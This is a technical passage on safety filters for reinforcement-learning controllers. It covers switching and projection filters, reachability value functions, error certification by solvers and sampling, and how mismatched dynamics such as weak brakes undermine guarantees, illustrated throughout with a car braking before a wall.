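The task policy only maximises reward. The recovery policy minimises the critic's value, either by gradient descent on the critic or by planning with a learned model of the dynamics.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's discount and the threshold for each task, with γ between 0.5 and 0.85 and ε between 0.05 and 0.35. Because the critic discounts future failures, an accurate critic with these settings triggers the recovery policy only two to eight steps, depending on the task, before a failure that is certain to happen. A larger γ gives earlier warning, but it spreads high values so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

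The task policy is trained on the action it proposed, even when the robot executed a different one. Suppose the task policy proposes accelerating towards the wall and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the task policy were trained on the executed action, it would learn what braking leads to but not what happens when it proposes to accelerate. Its estimate for accelerating may then stay high, and it may keep proposing to accelerate. When trained on the proposed action, it learns that proposing to accelerate here results in a slower car and little progress, which is true of an environment that includes the filter.

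The safety critic must be trained on the action that was executed rather than the one the policy proposed. Otherwise, when the filter overrides a proposal to accelerate towards a wall and no crash follows, the critic would learn that accelerating was safe, and the filter would stop blocking it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the opposite advice, recommending that the task critic learn from the executed action, because using the proposed action would assign outcomes to actions that were never taken. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, say that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action because they learn only from the current policy's own actions. Off-policy algorithms can store either action and treat the filter as an expert to learn from. Storing the executed action gives correct values for the unfiltered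 environment, but no data about the unsafe actions that the filter replaced. A policy that maximises over all actions then relies on untested value estimates, as it does when it learns from a fixed dataset.

In Recovery RL's block-lifting task, the robot rarely succeeded when the task policy trained on executed actions. Skipping pretraining also made performance much worse, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm. The robot performed well with as few as 1,000 recorded transitions, but significantly worse with fewer.

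The recovery policy was already in control in 95% to 98% of Recovery RL's failures in block lifting and 83% to 86% in the maze, depending on the type of recovery policy. In obstacle avoidance on the physical robot, it was not in control in any of the failures, so the critic had missed the danger. In these figures, a late warning counts as a failure of the recovery policy. With only a few steps of warning, lateness may explain many of these failures.

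### Projecting onto the barrier condition

Switching replaces the whole action even when a small change would be enough. A projection filter executes the allowed action that is closest to the proposed one. With a control barrier function h and a proposed action aₚ, it solves

minimise ‖a − aₚ‖² subject to ∇h(s)·f(s, a) ≥ −κh(s).

In many mechanical systems the action enters the dynamics linearly, so f(s, a) = f₀(s) + G(s)a. The constraint then has the form c·a ≥ e, where c = Gᵀ∇h and e = −κh − ∇h·f₀, and the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. If this is the only constraint, the solution has a formula. The filter keeps aₚ if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise executes

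a = aₚ + (e − c·aₚ) c/‖c‖².

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this formula to filter 4,096 simulated environments in parallel.

For the moving car with h = V, the constraint is a ≤ b(κV/v − 1). At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the wall, with κ = 1 per second, this gives the limit from the earlier example, a ≤ −2.5 m/s². If the policy proposes accelerating at 5 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. A switching filter with a threshold of zero would let the car accelerate, because one step at 5 m/s² leaves V at about 4.6 metres, above the threshold. If the car coasts at 10 m/s, the projection filter starts braking gently 20 metres from the wall, while the switching filter doesn't brake until 10 metres.

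The barrier condition assumes continuous control, but a digital controller holds each action for a time step. For a robot whose velocity can be set directly, Yang and colleagues prove that h can then fall below zero, but only by an amount that goes to zero as the time step does. They suggest steps of 0.01 seconds or less.

Projection in this form requires ∇h and a formula for how the action affects the state. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the formula by using a learned critic Q(s, a) in the barrier condition. Its filter looks for an acceptable action by taking gradient steps on the critic, backed by a fallback policy.

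### Putting safety into the training objective

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the safety value function in training, so that the policy can run without a filter. Let S be the largest safe set, Rᵖ(s) the expected return of policy p from state s, and Vᵖ(s) the worst margin under that policy. Ganai and colleagues give the objective, which in the sign convention used here is

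maximise the average over starting states of { Rᵖ(s) if s is in S, Vᵖ(s) if it is not },

subject to Vᵖ(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state in S.

The policy maximises reward in states from which it can stay safe, and minimises the worst violation in all other states. Older constrained methods limit the average safety violation over many runs, which still allows an occasional crash.

The algorithm has to learn S along with the policy. It uses an additional network, the multiplier λ(s), which sets how much safety counts at each state. Training repeats four steps:

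1. Collect transitions with the current policy.
2. Update a reward critic and a safety critic.
3. Change the policy to increase the reward value plus λ(s) times the safety value.
4. Raise λ(s) where the safety value is negative.

In states where some policy can keep the system safe, the multiplier λ stops growing once the constraint holds, but in states where no policy can, it keeps growing until safety outweighs reward. The paper proves that training converges to a local optimum when the networks learn at suitably different speeds.

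*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several weaknesses of the method, which assumes deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy. Outside the safe set, its objective does not ensure a return to safety even when some control could achieve it. The training signal can also be weak, because improving a trajectory without changing its worst moment does not change the value of any state before that moment.

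### Learning only from acceptable actions

A policy trained only on a log of past operation should stay close to actions whose outcomes the log contains. FISOR, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), first learns a safety value function from the log, then learns a reward value function, and finally trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each action separately. In a safe state, actions that the safety critic classifies as unsafe get a weight of zero, and the weights of the others increase with expected reward. In an unsafe state, the weights increase with expected safety.

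FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) explain in *Safe Score Matching* why this helps. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe while driving straight is not. A common type of policy draws actions from a single bell curve, and a curve that covers left and right also covers driving straight. A diffusion model can represent the two safe options separately.

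Li and colleagues extend the idea to online learning, where the policy collects new data. They train the diffusion model to follow the reward critic's gradient among acceptable actions in states that the safety critic classifies as safe, and the safety critic's gradient in other states. Starting from almost the same point, a simulated drone using the policy passed the obstacles on the left in some runs and on the right in others. They add that the guarantee does not carry over from the exact safety value function to the learned one.

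Weighted imitation is sensitive to errors in the critics because its weights are exponential. FISOR multiplies the estimated reward advantage by 3 before taking the exponential, so overestimating the advantage by 1 makes an action's weight about 20 times too large, unless the designer caps the weights. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the policy along the critics' gradients while keeping it close to the logged actions. It increases reward for safe actions in safe states and safety for unsafe actions in unsafe states. It discards unsafe actions in safe states, and transitions where the estimates for the state and the action contradict each other.

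Keswani and colleagues use a policy that generates an action in one pass instead of the several that diffusion needs. At run time, the policy generates several candidate actions, varies them less when the state appears close to danger, and filters them with the critics. They report that the method met the cost limit on every task they tested. A cost limit caps the total amount of violation, which is a weaker requirement than avoiding every failure.

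### Filtering in training or only at deployment

A designer can train a policy without a filter and add one at deployment. The policy can then crash during training, which rules out training on most real machines. It also trains under different conditions from those at deployment, where the filter overrides its unsafe actions. If the policy often outputs unsafe actions near the edge of the safe set, the filter repeatedly overrides them, and the system may jerk back and forth, a problem called chattering.

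If the filter is present in training as well, the policy can adapt to it. Oh and colleagues prove that, in theory, training with the filter does not reduce performance. They assume a perfect filter, which changes only the actions that would take the system out of the largest safe set and always replaces them with safe ones. Such a filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so that policy has the same return with or without the filter. The filter makes every other policy safe, so none can do better. A policy that is optimal with the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place and training starts inside the safe set. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for two-player games in which both players commit to safe actions.

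The proofs do not cover what happens when someone removes the filter, but two experiments measured this. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a filter that uses a model to look for a safe sequence of actions. Their filtered training also started every run from a safe state and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the filter's correction. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, in some cases with an added reward term that penalised unsafe proposed actions.

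| Training | Filter at deployment | No filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, no filter | 200 | 222 |
| Drone, filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Drone, filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Drone, filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Point robot, neither filter nor reward term | not tested | 51.4% |
| Point robot, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Point robot, filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
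| Point robot, reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |

The drone figures are returns out of a possible 250, and the robot figures are success rates. Once the filters were removed, the drone trained with a small penalty could hardly fly the course, and the robot trained with a filter alone did worse than one trained without a filter. Penalties largely corrected this. But the robot trained with the reward term alone did almost as well as the one trained with both, so most of the safe behaviour that remained without a filter probably came from the reward term. The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when the drone violated constraints in about 0.2% of steps with a filter and 83% with neither a filter nor a penalty.

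A high return also does not mean that a drone policy was safe without the filter. All the drone policies violated constraints without it, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

Policies become dependent on the filter partly because projection hides the differences between unsafe actions. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the projection filter turns every proposal above −2.5 m/s² into exactly −2.5. Proposals to coast and to accelerate therefore have the same result, and the policy gets no signal to prefer either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two designs. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as Recovery RL does. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy and passes gradients through it. Aliasing does more harm in the second design,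 because the gradient in the direction of the correction is exactly zero. A penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the signal, and with such remedies the second design matched or beat the first on a range of tasks.

Penalizing a policy for blocked actions does not always teach it to act safely without the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies that lost 100 points of reward for every blocked action did worse once the shield was removed than policies trained without one. The paper suggests that the penalty comes so long before the potential crash that the policy struggles to learn what the danger is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually, by applying it with a probability that falls over time. The policy then experiences the consequences of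 some unsafe actions, so this method suits only tasks where failures during training are acceptable.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter for a drifting car made smaller corrections as training went on. This is a sign that the policy was learning to propose safer actions, but only a test without the filter could show how much the policy still depended on it.

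### When the value function is wrong

The four uses differ in how an error in V reaches the system:

| Use | Check at run time | If V is too high | Does the policy come to depend on a filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | The value of each action | The fallback starts too late | Often, if it trains with one and no penalty |
| Projection | The barrier condition for each action | The correction is too weak | Often, and aliasing adds to the problem |
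| Constrained training | None | The policy learns to enter unsafe states | No, there is none |
| Offline learning | None, or a check of candidate actions | The policy imitates dangerous actions | Unlikely, since it trains without one |

Suppose the learned V for the car is 2 metres too high everywhere. With a coasting policy at 10 m/s and a threshold of zero, the switching filter starts braking about 8 metres from the wall instead of 10, and the car hits the wall at roughly 4.5 m/s. The projection filter, with κ = 1, starts braking at 18 metres but slows the car towards a stop 2 metres beyond the wall, so the car hits the wall at about 3.4 m/s. Full braking from 18 metres would have stopped it 8 metres short of the wall.

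Raising the threshold by 2 metres would correct this error. Errors that vary from state to state are harder to correct, especially for projection, which uses the gradient of V as well as its value. V can be accurate to within a few centimetres while its gradient is badly wrong. A switching filter can compare V with its threshold without using the gradient, but it also needs a good fallback policy. Some failures of Recovery RL, for example, occurred while the recovery policy was in control.

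If V is too low, a filter intervenes when it doesn't need to, and the system may never reach its goal. In constrained training, the policy likewise gives up reward to escape from states that were already safe.

A run-time check adds little protection if it uses the same critic that shaped the policy, because a dangerous action that the critic rated safe in training will probably pass again. Training with a flawed filter can even increase the risk, because maximising reward will lead the policy towards states that the filter wrongly accepts if the reward is higher there.

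## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are known but the value function is learned

If the safety value function is exact and the dynamics are correct, a switching filter prevents every failure, however bad the nominal policy is. A learned function loses this guarantee, but a designer can recover part of it by proving a bound on the function's errors or by testing the function on many sampled states.

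### The ideal theorem

Suppose the system starts in a state where V is positive, and a switching filter accepts a proposed action a only if V(f(s, a)) > 0 and otherwise takes the action that maximizes V(f(s, a)). Then the system never enters the failure set.

To prove this, suppose V(s) > 0 at some step. By the Bellman equation, V(s) is the smaller of ℓ(s) and maxₐ V(f(s, a)), so both are positive. The current state is not a failure because ℓ(s) is positive, and some action leads to a state with positive V because the maximum is positive. The filter executes either a proposal that passed the check or the best action, so V is also positive at the next step, where the same argument applies.

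The proof assumes nothing about the nominal policy, which could be untrained or even hostile. It does assume the following:

- The real system follows f exactly, with no outside disturbance.
- V is exact for f at every state.
- The filter knows the full state without error.
- The system starts inside the safe set.
- The margin function is negative in every state that should count as a failure.
- V covers an unlimited horizon, or the run ends before the horizon does.
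- The filter finds the best action, and the system executes it without delay.
- The filter checks every action, and no failure occurs between two checks.

If the value function V has a horizon of only two seconds, a positive value means that the system can stay safe for two seconds. After one step, the guarantee covers only the rest of that time. A filter that requires a new two-second guarantee at every step may therefore reach a state where no action provides one.

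For continuous time, *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) adds three regularity conditions: the dynamics are bounded and continuous, nearby states change at similar rates under the same action, and the allowed actions form a closed and bounded set. Choosing the action that optimizes the Hamiltonian then keeps the system inside the safe set.

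The proof works for any function that is positive only outside the failure set, provided that from every state where the function is positive, some action leads to another such state. The function doesn't have to satisfy the full Bellman equation, so it can be far from the true V and still make a safe filter. For example, the conservative function d − v²/5 for the car is 40 metres too low at 20 m/s, but a filter that uses it never lets the car hit the wall.

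### One overestimated state is enough

Even a tiny error in the other direction can cause a crash. Suppose the learned function for the car is exact except where the true V lies between −0.2 and 0, where it is slightly positive. If the car is coasting at 10 m/s and V is just above zero, the filter accepts one more step, which lowers V by 0.2 metres. V is now negative, so the car will hit the wall at up to 1.4 m/s even under full braking, and no action can prevent this even if the function is correct at every later state.

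This can happen even when the training loss is low. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach's training as minimising the average residual over uniformly sampled states. Suppose V is wrong by a metre in a patch that covers one part in 100,000 of the state space. The patch adds only a hundredth of a millimetre to the average error, and a batch of 65,000 random points will contain, on average, less than one point from it. *ConDR* notes that a neural method recovers the exact V only if the residual is zero everywhere in the domain.

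In practice, the errors can be much larger than a small patch. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) trained value functions for tasks in which a vehicle must reach a target without entering a failure set. Sometimes the function predicted success and the learned policy then failed. This happened at rates of 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with three state variables, and 20% for a lunar lander with six. These errors came from the learning, not from discounting. Discounting errs on the cautious side for this combined task, so the exact discounted solution would never predict success wrongly.

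Hsu and colleagues then simulated the learned policy from each state instead of using the network's value. The false-success rate for the cars fell to zero by construction, because the prediction and the test were the same simulation.

### Subtracting the largest error

Write V̂ for the learned function. If a designer can prove that |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ e at every state, then

V̂(s) > e implies V(s) ≥ V̂(s) − e > 0.

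Keeping only the states with V̂ above e therefore leaves only safe states, but it may exclude some safe states with a true value of up to 2e. With e = 0.5 metres, the car at 10 m/s might have to stay 11 metres from the wall instead of 10.

The bound proves that an escape exists, but not that choosing actions with the learned function will lead to it. The action that looks best under V̂ can lead to a state whose true value is 2e below the best available, because V̂ may be e too high at the chosen state and e too low at the better one. This loss can recur at every step, so at 50 steps per second, an error of 1 centimetre could in the worst case reduce clearance by a metre every second. A complete guarantee therefore also needs a check on the fallback policy, or a proof that the learned set meets the two conditions in the ideal theorem.

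### From a residual to an error bound

Computing e directly requires knowing V, but a bound on the residual gives a bound on e, and the residual depends only on the learned function and the dynamics.

For functions trained like DeepReach's, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, derive

e = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Here ε₁ is the largest difference between V̂ and the margin at the final time T, and ε₂ is the largest residual at any state and time. The residual is an error in the rate at which V changes, so it can accumulate over the remaining time. If ε₁ is 0.05 metres and ε₂ is 0.1 metres per second, V̂ is accurate to within 0.25 metres two seconds before T.

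Both bounds must hold at every state, so testing samples is not enough. Solanki and colleagues use dReal, an automated solver for formulas over the real numbers, to check whether the residual exceeds ε₂ at any state and time. dReal either proves that it never does or returns a possible counterexample. A proof is valid, but a counterexample may be spurious because the solver works to a small numerical tolerance. After a counterexample, they retrain the network with extra samples near it and run the solver again.

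They tried this on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control. It has the same dynamics as the car. The network had one layer of 16 units. Certifying an error of e = 0.30 took 1,367 seconds. At 0.27 the solver found a counterexample within 22 seconds, and after they retrained the network, certification took 2,735 seconds. They reached 0.243 after another 5,537 seconds but could not train the network to the next target, 0.219. The function that defined the initial set had a minimum of −0.5, so the best certified error was about half the magnitude of that minimum.

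Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to functions learned from a discounted Bellman equation. Write B for the Bellman update, which is a contraction with factor γ, and suppose that one update changes the learned function by at most ς at any state. The exact solution V does not change under B, so

|V̂ − V| ≤ |V̂ − BV̂| + |BV̂ − BV| ≤ ς + γ|V̂ − V|,

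where each term stands for the largest difference over all states. Rearranging gives

e = ς/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the residual by 20 at γ = 0.95 and by 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so raising γ to reduce discount bias makes the certificate much looser.

The same argument applies to the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues but is less useful there, because e measures the distance to the discounted solution. That solution can be positive at irrecoverable states, so V̂ > e does not prove that a state is safe.

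The 2026 certificate avoids this bias by using a different value function, which adds up a discounted cost that is negative inside a target set and zero outside. The total is therefore negative exactly where the system can reach the target within the horizon. The paper also derives the bound e = max(ε₂/λ, ε₀) from the corresponding differential equation. Here ε₂ is again the largest residual, λ is the discount rate per second, and ε₀ is the largest error at the start, when the true value is zero.

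In the experiment, the researchers trained a network with two layers of 40 units on a double integrator. They used dReal to prove that the residual was at most 0.1 throughout a square region of positions and speeds. With λ = 1 per second, this gives e = 0.1, about ten times the difference they saw between the network and a numerical solution. The bound on V also requires the learned function to be accurate at the edge of the region, where trajectories can leave it, but the reported check covered only the residual.

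A more serious limitation for obstacle avoidance is that this certificate can't prove that any state is safe from failure. An estimate below −e proves that the system can reach the target, which is useful if the target is a goal. If the target is a failure set, proving that the system will stay out of it would take an estimate above e. But the true value is never above zero, so an estimate within e of it is never above e.

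### How far exact certification scales

A designer can also skip V and certify a learned control barrier function h. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check two conditions:

- h is negative at every failure state.
- Wherever h is not negative, some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition.

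These are the continuous-time counterparts of the two conditions in the ideal theorem. If they hold, some control signal keeps the system inside the learned set, even if h is not close to V.

The method divides the state space into small regions and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics in each one. If the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the conditions hold in a region, that region is finished. Otherwise, the method splits the region and recomputes the bounds on each part. Most splits occur where h or the barrier condition is close to zero.

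This is much faster than using dReal. On one benchmark the time fell from 635 seconds to 1.7, and a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, whereas dReal timed out. But the size of the network is only part of the difficulty, since the hardest benchmark needed 3 million regions and 2,147 seconds for a network with just two layers of 64 units.

*SCORE* (2026) tested how dimension affects a related problem, certifying the states from which a system settles to rest. With ten minutes per task, methods that combine neural networks with solvers like dReal failed beyond two state variables. Sum-of-squares programming, an algebraic method for polynomial functions, stopped at 20. The paper's own method reached 500, but it gives a statistical certificate instead of a proof.

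Failure to certify a system as safe also does not mean that it is unsafe. Verifiers such as the one in *Closing the Loop* (2026) replace the exact set of reachable states with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set touches an obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the exact set may not touch it.

Value functions can be learned for systems with many more dimensions than proof methods can handle. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. For systems of that size, designers usually have to rely on statistical evidence instead of proof.

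### Sampling instead of proof

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test the learned function together with its own policy. Let J(s) be the worst margin when the system starts at s and follows the learned safety policy. They define

δ = max { V̂(s) : J(s) ≤ 0 },

the highest learned value of any state from which the policy fails. Every state with V̂ above δ is safe, because if the policy failed from there, δ would be at least as high as that state's value. Unlike the uniform error e, this correction covers the policy as well as the function, so nothing leaks away at each step. It can also be negative, in which case the learned function was too cautious and the safe set grows.

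Finding δ exactly would require testing every state. The method instead samples N states, simulates the policy from each, and raises the threshold to the highest learned value among those that failed. It then samples again above the new threshold and stops when a round has no failures, usually after three or four rounds. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of the remaining states are unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. The formula does not contain the number of state variables, which is why sampling works for large systems.

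A single threshold for the whole state space can be needlessly conservative. In a test where a car had to avoid a circle of radius 0.25 metres, a deliberately undertrained network required a correction of 0.37 metres. The worst errors were all near one heading, but the correction applied to every heading. Using a second network to sort states into ten groups, each with its own threshold, made the certified set 35% larger. In a nine-variable problem with three cars avoiding one another, the single threshold removed 26% of the learned safe set.

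Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow some of the samples to fail. If k of N sampled states fail, the bound ε is the smallest number that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failing fraction were ε. Scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on every state with the same condition on random samples, gives this formula. So does conformal prediction, which uses held-out test cases to put error limits on a model's predictions. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation.

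In the three-car problem, one test had 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples, or 0.0198%. At 90% confidence, the bound on the failing fraction is 0.021%. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the bound rises only to about 0.027%, because demanding more confidence loosens it very little when the sample is large. Relaxing the safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, which allows more failures, increased the certified volume by 45%.

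### What a small failing fraction leaves out

The fraction refers to states drawn at random, which is not how a filtered system visits them. A task policy that heads for the obstacle brings the system to the edge of the safe set, where a learned function is most likely to have the wrong sign.

In the car example, a small fraction of mislabelled states can cause a much larger fraction of runs to fail. Suppose speeds range up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 metres, and the learned V is 2 centimetres too high everywhere. The states it wrongly labels safe form a strip 2 centimetres wide along the boundary, which is about 0.023% of all the states it labels safe. A sampled test would give this function a bound much like the one for the three cars. If the car coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s from a random distance, with a filter that acts 50 times a second, it moves 20 centimetres per step. It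 therefore lands in the strip in one run out of ten, and each of those runs ends in a collision, although at less than half a metre per second.

For the bound to hold, the designer must also fix the set before drawing the final samples. A designer who picks the best of ten thresholds using the same samples must multiply β by ten. The simulations cover a limited horizon and use the assumed dynamics, so the test cannot detect an error in how the brakes are modeled. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

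### Kinds of guarantee

Papers use the word "guarantee" for statements of very different strength:

| Kind | Meaning | Typical support |
|---|---|---|
| For every state | No state in the set leads to failure | The ideal theorem, or a certificate for the learned function and its fallback |
| For most states | With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe | Simulations from randomly sampled states |
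| Per run | With confidence 1 − β, a run fails with probability at most p | Test runs of the complete filtered system |
| In expectation | The average failure rate or cost stays below a limit | Constrained training, or conformal prediction in its usual form |

A guarantee that holds for every state implies all the other guarantees for runs that start in the set, but one that holds only for most states implies little about runs, as the coasting car example shows.

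Conformal prediction in its usual form guarantees an error rate only on average over the random choice of test states, so the rate for a particular set of states can be higher. Suppose a designer draws 99 states and sets the threshold just high enough to exclude every one that fails. Averaged over many repetitions of this procedure, a new state is above the threshold and unsafe at most 1% of the time. But in any single repetition, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% can be as high as 37%. Bounding the rate at a stated confidence level removes this problem but requires more samples. Adaptive conformal methods, which adjust their limits during operation, also control an average, taken over time.

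A small probability of failure per step can become a large one over a long run. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a run of 1,000 steps would fail 63% of the time.

Testing whole runs, with the task policy and the filter together, gives the most direct evidence about runs. The formula for sampled states applies, with runs in place of states. If 1,000 independent runs produce no collision, then with 95% confidence the probability of a collision in a run is at most 0.3%. This bound applies only to the tested policy, filter and distribution of starting states, so it no longer applies if the designer retrains the task policy, even if the filter stays the same.

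## How wrong dynamics turn a safe set into an unsafe one

All the guarantees so far assume that the real system follows the dynamics f. Suppose V for the car is exact, with no learning error, for brakes that deliver 5 m/s², but the real brakes deliver at most 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, a switching filter with a threshold of zero starts braking 10 metres from the wall, but the real car needs 12.5 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

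### How the value drifts

Let f be the assumed dynamics and f + Δf the real ones, where Δf may depend on both the state and the action. Along the real trajectory, V changes at the rate

∇V·(f + Δf) = ∇V·f + ∇V·Δf.

The model predicts that V changes at the rate ∇V·f, and the mismatch Δf adds ∇V·Δf to that rate. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) splits the rate of change of a control barrier function in the same way.

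For the car, ∇V = (1, −v/5). Under full braking the speed falls by 4 m/s every second instead of the modelled 5, so Δf = (0, 1) and the drift is −v/5. At 10 m/s, V therefore falls by 2 metres per second, although the model predicts that full braking keeps it constant. The drift shrinks as the car slows, and over the whole stop it adds up to the distance travelled divided by 5. This is 12.5/5 = 2.5 metres, the amount by which the model underestimates the stopping distance.

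Δf affects safety only through its component along the gradient of V. A side wind that pushes the car parallel to a long wall does not make it less safe. Brakes stronger than assumed make the drift positive, so the filter is just more cautious than it needs to be. *ConDR* likewise measures mismatch by how much the mismatch changes the Hamiltonian at the gradient of the learned function.

The gradient also determines how much a given error lowers V. At 20 m/s the same weak brakes make V fall by 4 metres per second at first, and by 10 metres in total over the stop. The total fall is v²/40, so a margin just large enough for one speed is too small for a higher one. With a threshold of 2.5 metres, the filter just manages to stop a car travelling at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s it starts braking 42.5 metres from the wall, but the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s. A threshold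 of 10 metres is enough for both speeds, but then a slowly moving car can't get closer to the wall than about 10 metres.

The damage also depends on which actions the filter uses. Starting from 10 m/s, the projection filter with κ = 1 never commands more than about 3.7 m/s² of braking. The real brakes can deliver that, so Δf is zero at every action the filter takes and the car stays clear of the wall. Starting from 20 m/s, the filter commands more than 4 m/s² once the car has slowed to about 15 m/s, and the car hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s, a failure that tests run only from 10 m/s would not reveal.

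### Kinds of mismatch

Weak brakes are one kind of mismatch among several, and their effects grow differently with speed:

| Difference between the car and the model | Extra stopping distance at 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25% more mass, same braking force | 2.5 m | 10 m |
| Downhill slope of 3° | 1.1 m | 4.6 m |
| Brakes that respond 0.3 seconds late | 3 m | 6 m |
| Hot brakes that deliver only 3 m/s² | 6.7 m | 26.7 m |

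The extra mass and a worn actuator are both parameter errors, meaning that the equations have the right form but contain a wrong number. The slope is an outside force that acts on the car whatever the driver does, whereas an error in the brakes appears only when the driver uses them. A test in which the car coasts would therefore reveal the slope but not the brake error. Wang and colleagues separate these two kinds of error by modeling mismatch as the sum of a part that depends only on the state and a part multiplied by the action.

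During a delay, the model predicts full braking while the real car coasts, so V falls at a rate equal to the speed v, and the loss is proportional to speed rather than to its square. A delay is one kind of unmodeled dynamics. *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2021) adapts the standard barrier-function proof to such dynamics.

The hot brakes are a different problem, because the state (d, v) does not include temperature. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, a car with cold brakes stops with 2 metres to spare, and one with hot brakes crashes. Both cars have the same distance and speed, so no function of those two variables can give the right value for both. A designer can add a temperature sensor or assume the worst temperature throughout, which treats many safe states as unsafe.

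Wang and colleagues tested safety filters on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that carried a payload, moved at constant speed and had to stay inside a rectangle. One filter used the Dubins car, a standard model whose state contains only position and heading, and which assumes that the robot turns at the commanded rate immediately. With this filter, the robot drove out of the rectangle. They also trained networks that included the current turning rate, using 120 recorded drives of about five seconds each. When they computed V from the average prediction of five such networks, the robot left the rectangle from both of the "safe" starting states they tried. These are only a few runs, but a single failure refutes a guarantee that covers every state in a set.

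Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured the effect of a missing variable more directly. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used only a colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also used an infrared camera succeeded in every trial. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, and the colour camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full. The model that used only this camera estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one.

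Both tasks used a world model, a neural network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how actions change that state. A designer can train V entirely on the world model's predictions, in which case any error in them counts as dynamics mismatch. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), once the situation was outside the training data, the world model predicted that the robot would jump from the failure region to a safe place.

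Such errors can be hard to detect. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters they tested let the car collide with an obstacle. One filter measured the disagreement among several networks, but this disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision because the networks made similar wrong predictions. Another compared the critic's value with its training target. The difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because both numbers came from the same wrong world model.

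Cao and Bansal also tested delay on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin, giving the world model observations that were ten steps old, or about two-thirds of a second. Of the throws that would have missed without a filter, the existing filters rescued far fewer than they did with fresh observations. The old images looked like ordinary training data, which is probably why disagreement among the networks gave little warning.

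### Two places where a model enters

The designer may use a model to construct V, and the filter may use one to predict the next state. When the brakes are weaker than modelled, an error in V is much worse than an error in the prediction. Suppose V is correct for the real brakes, d − v²/8, but the filter predicts with the old figure of 5 m/s². The filter only has to check whether the car may coast for one more step, and both models predict the same motion during coasting. It therefore starts braking at about 12.5 metres, and the car stops in time. If V is instead based on the old figure, the filter starts braking at 10 metres and the car crashes, even if the prediction is perfect.

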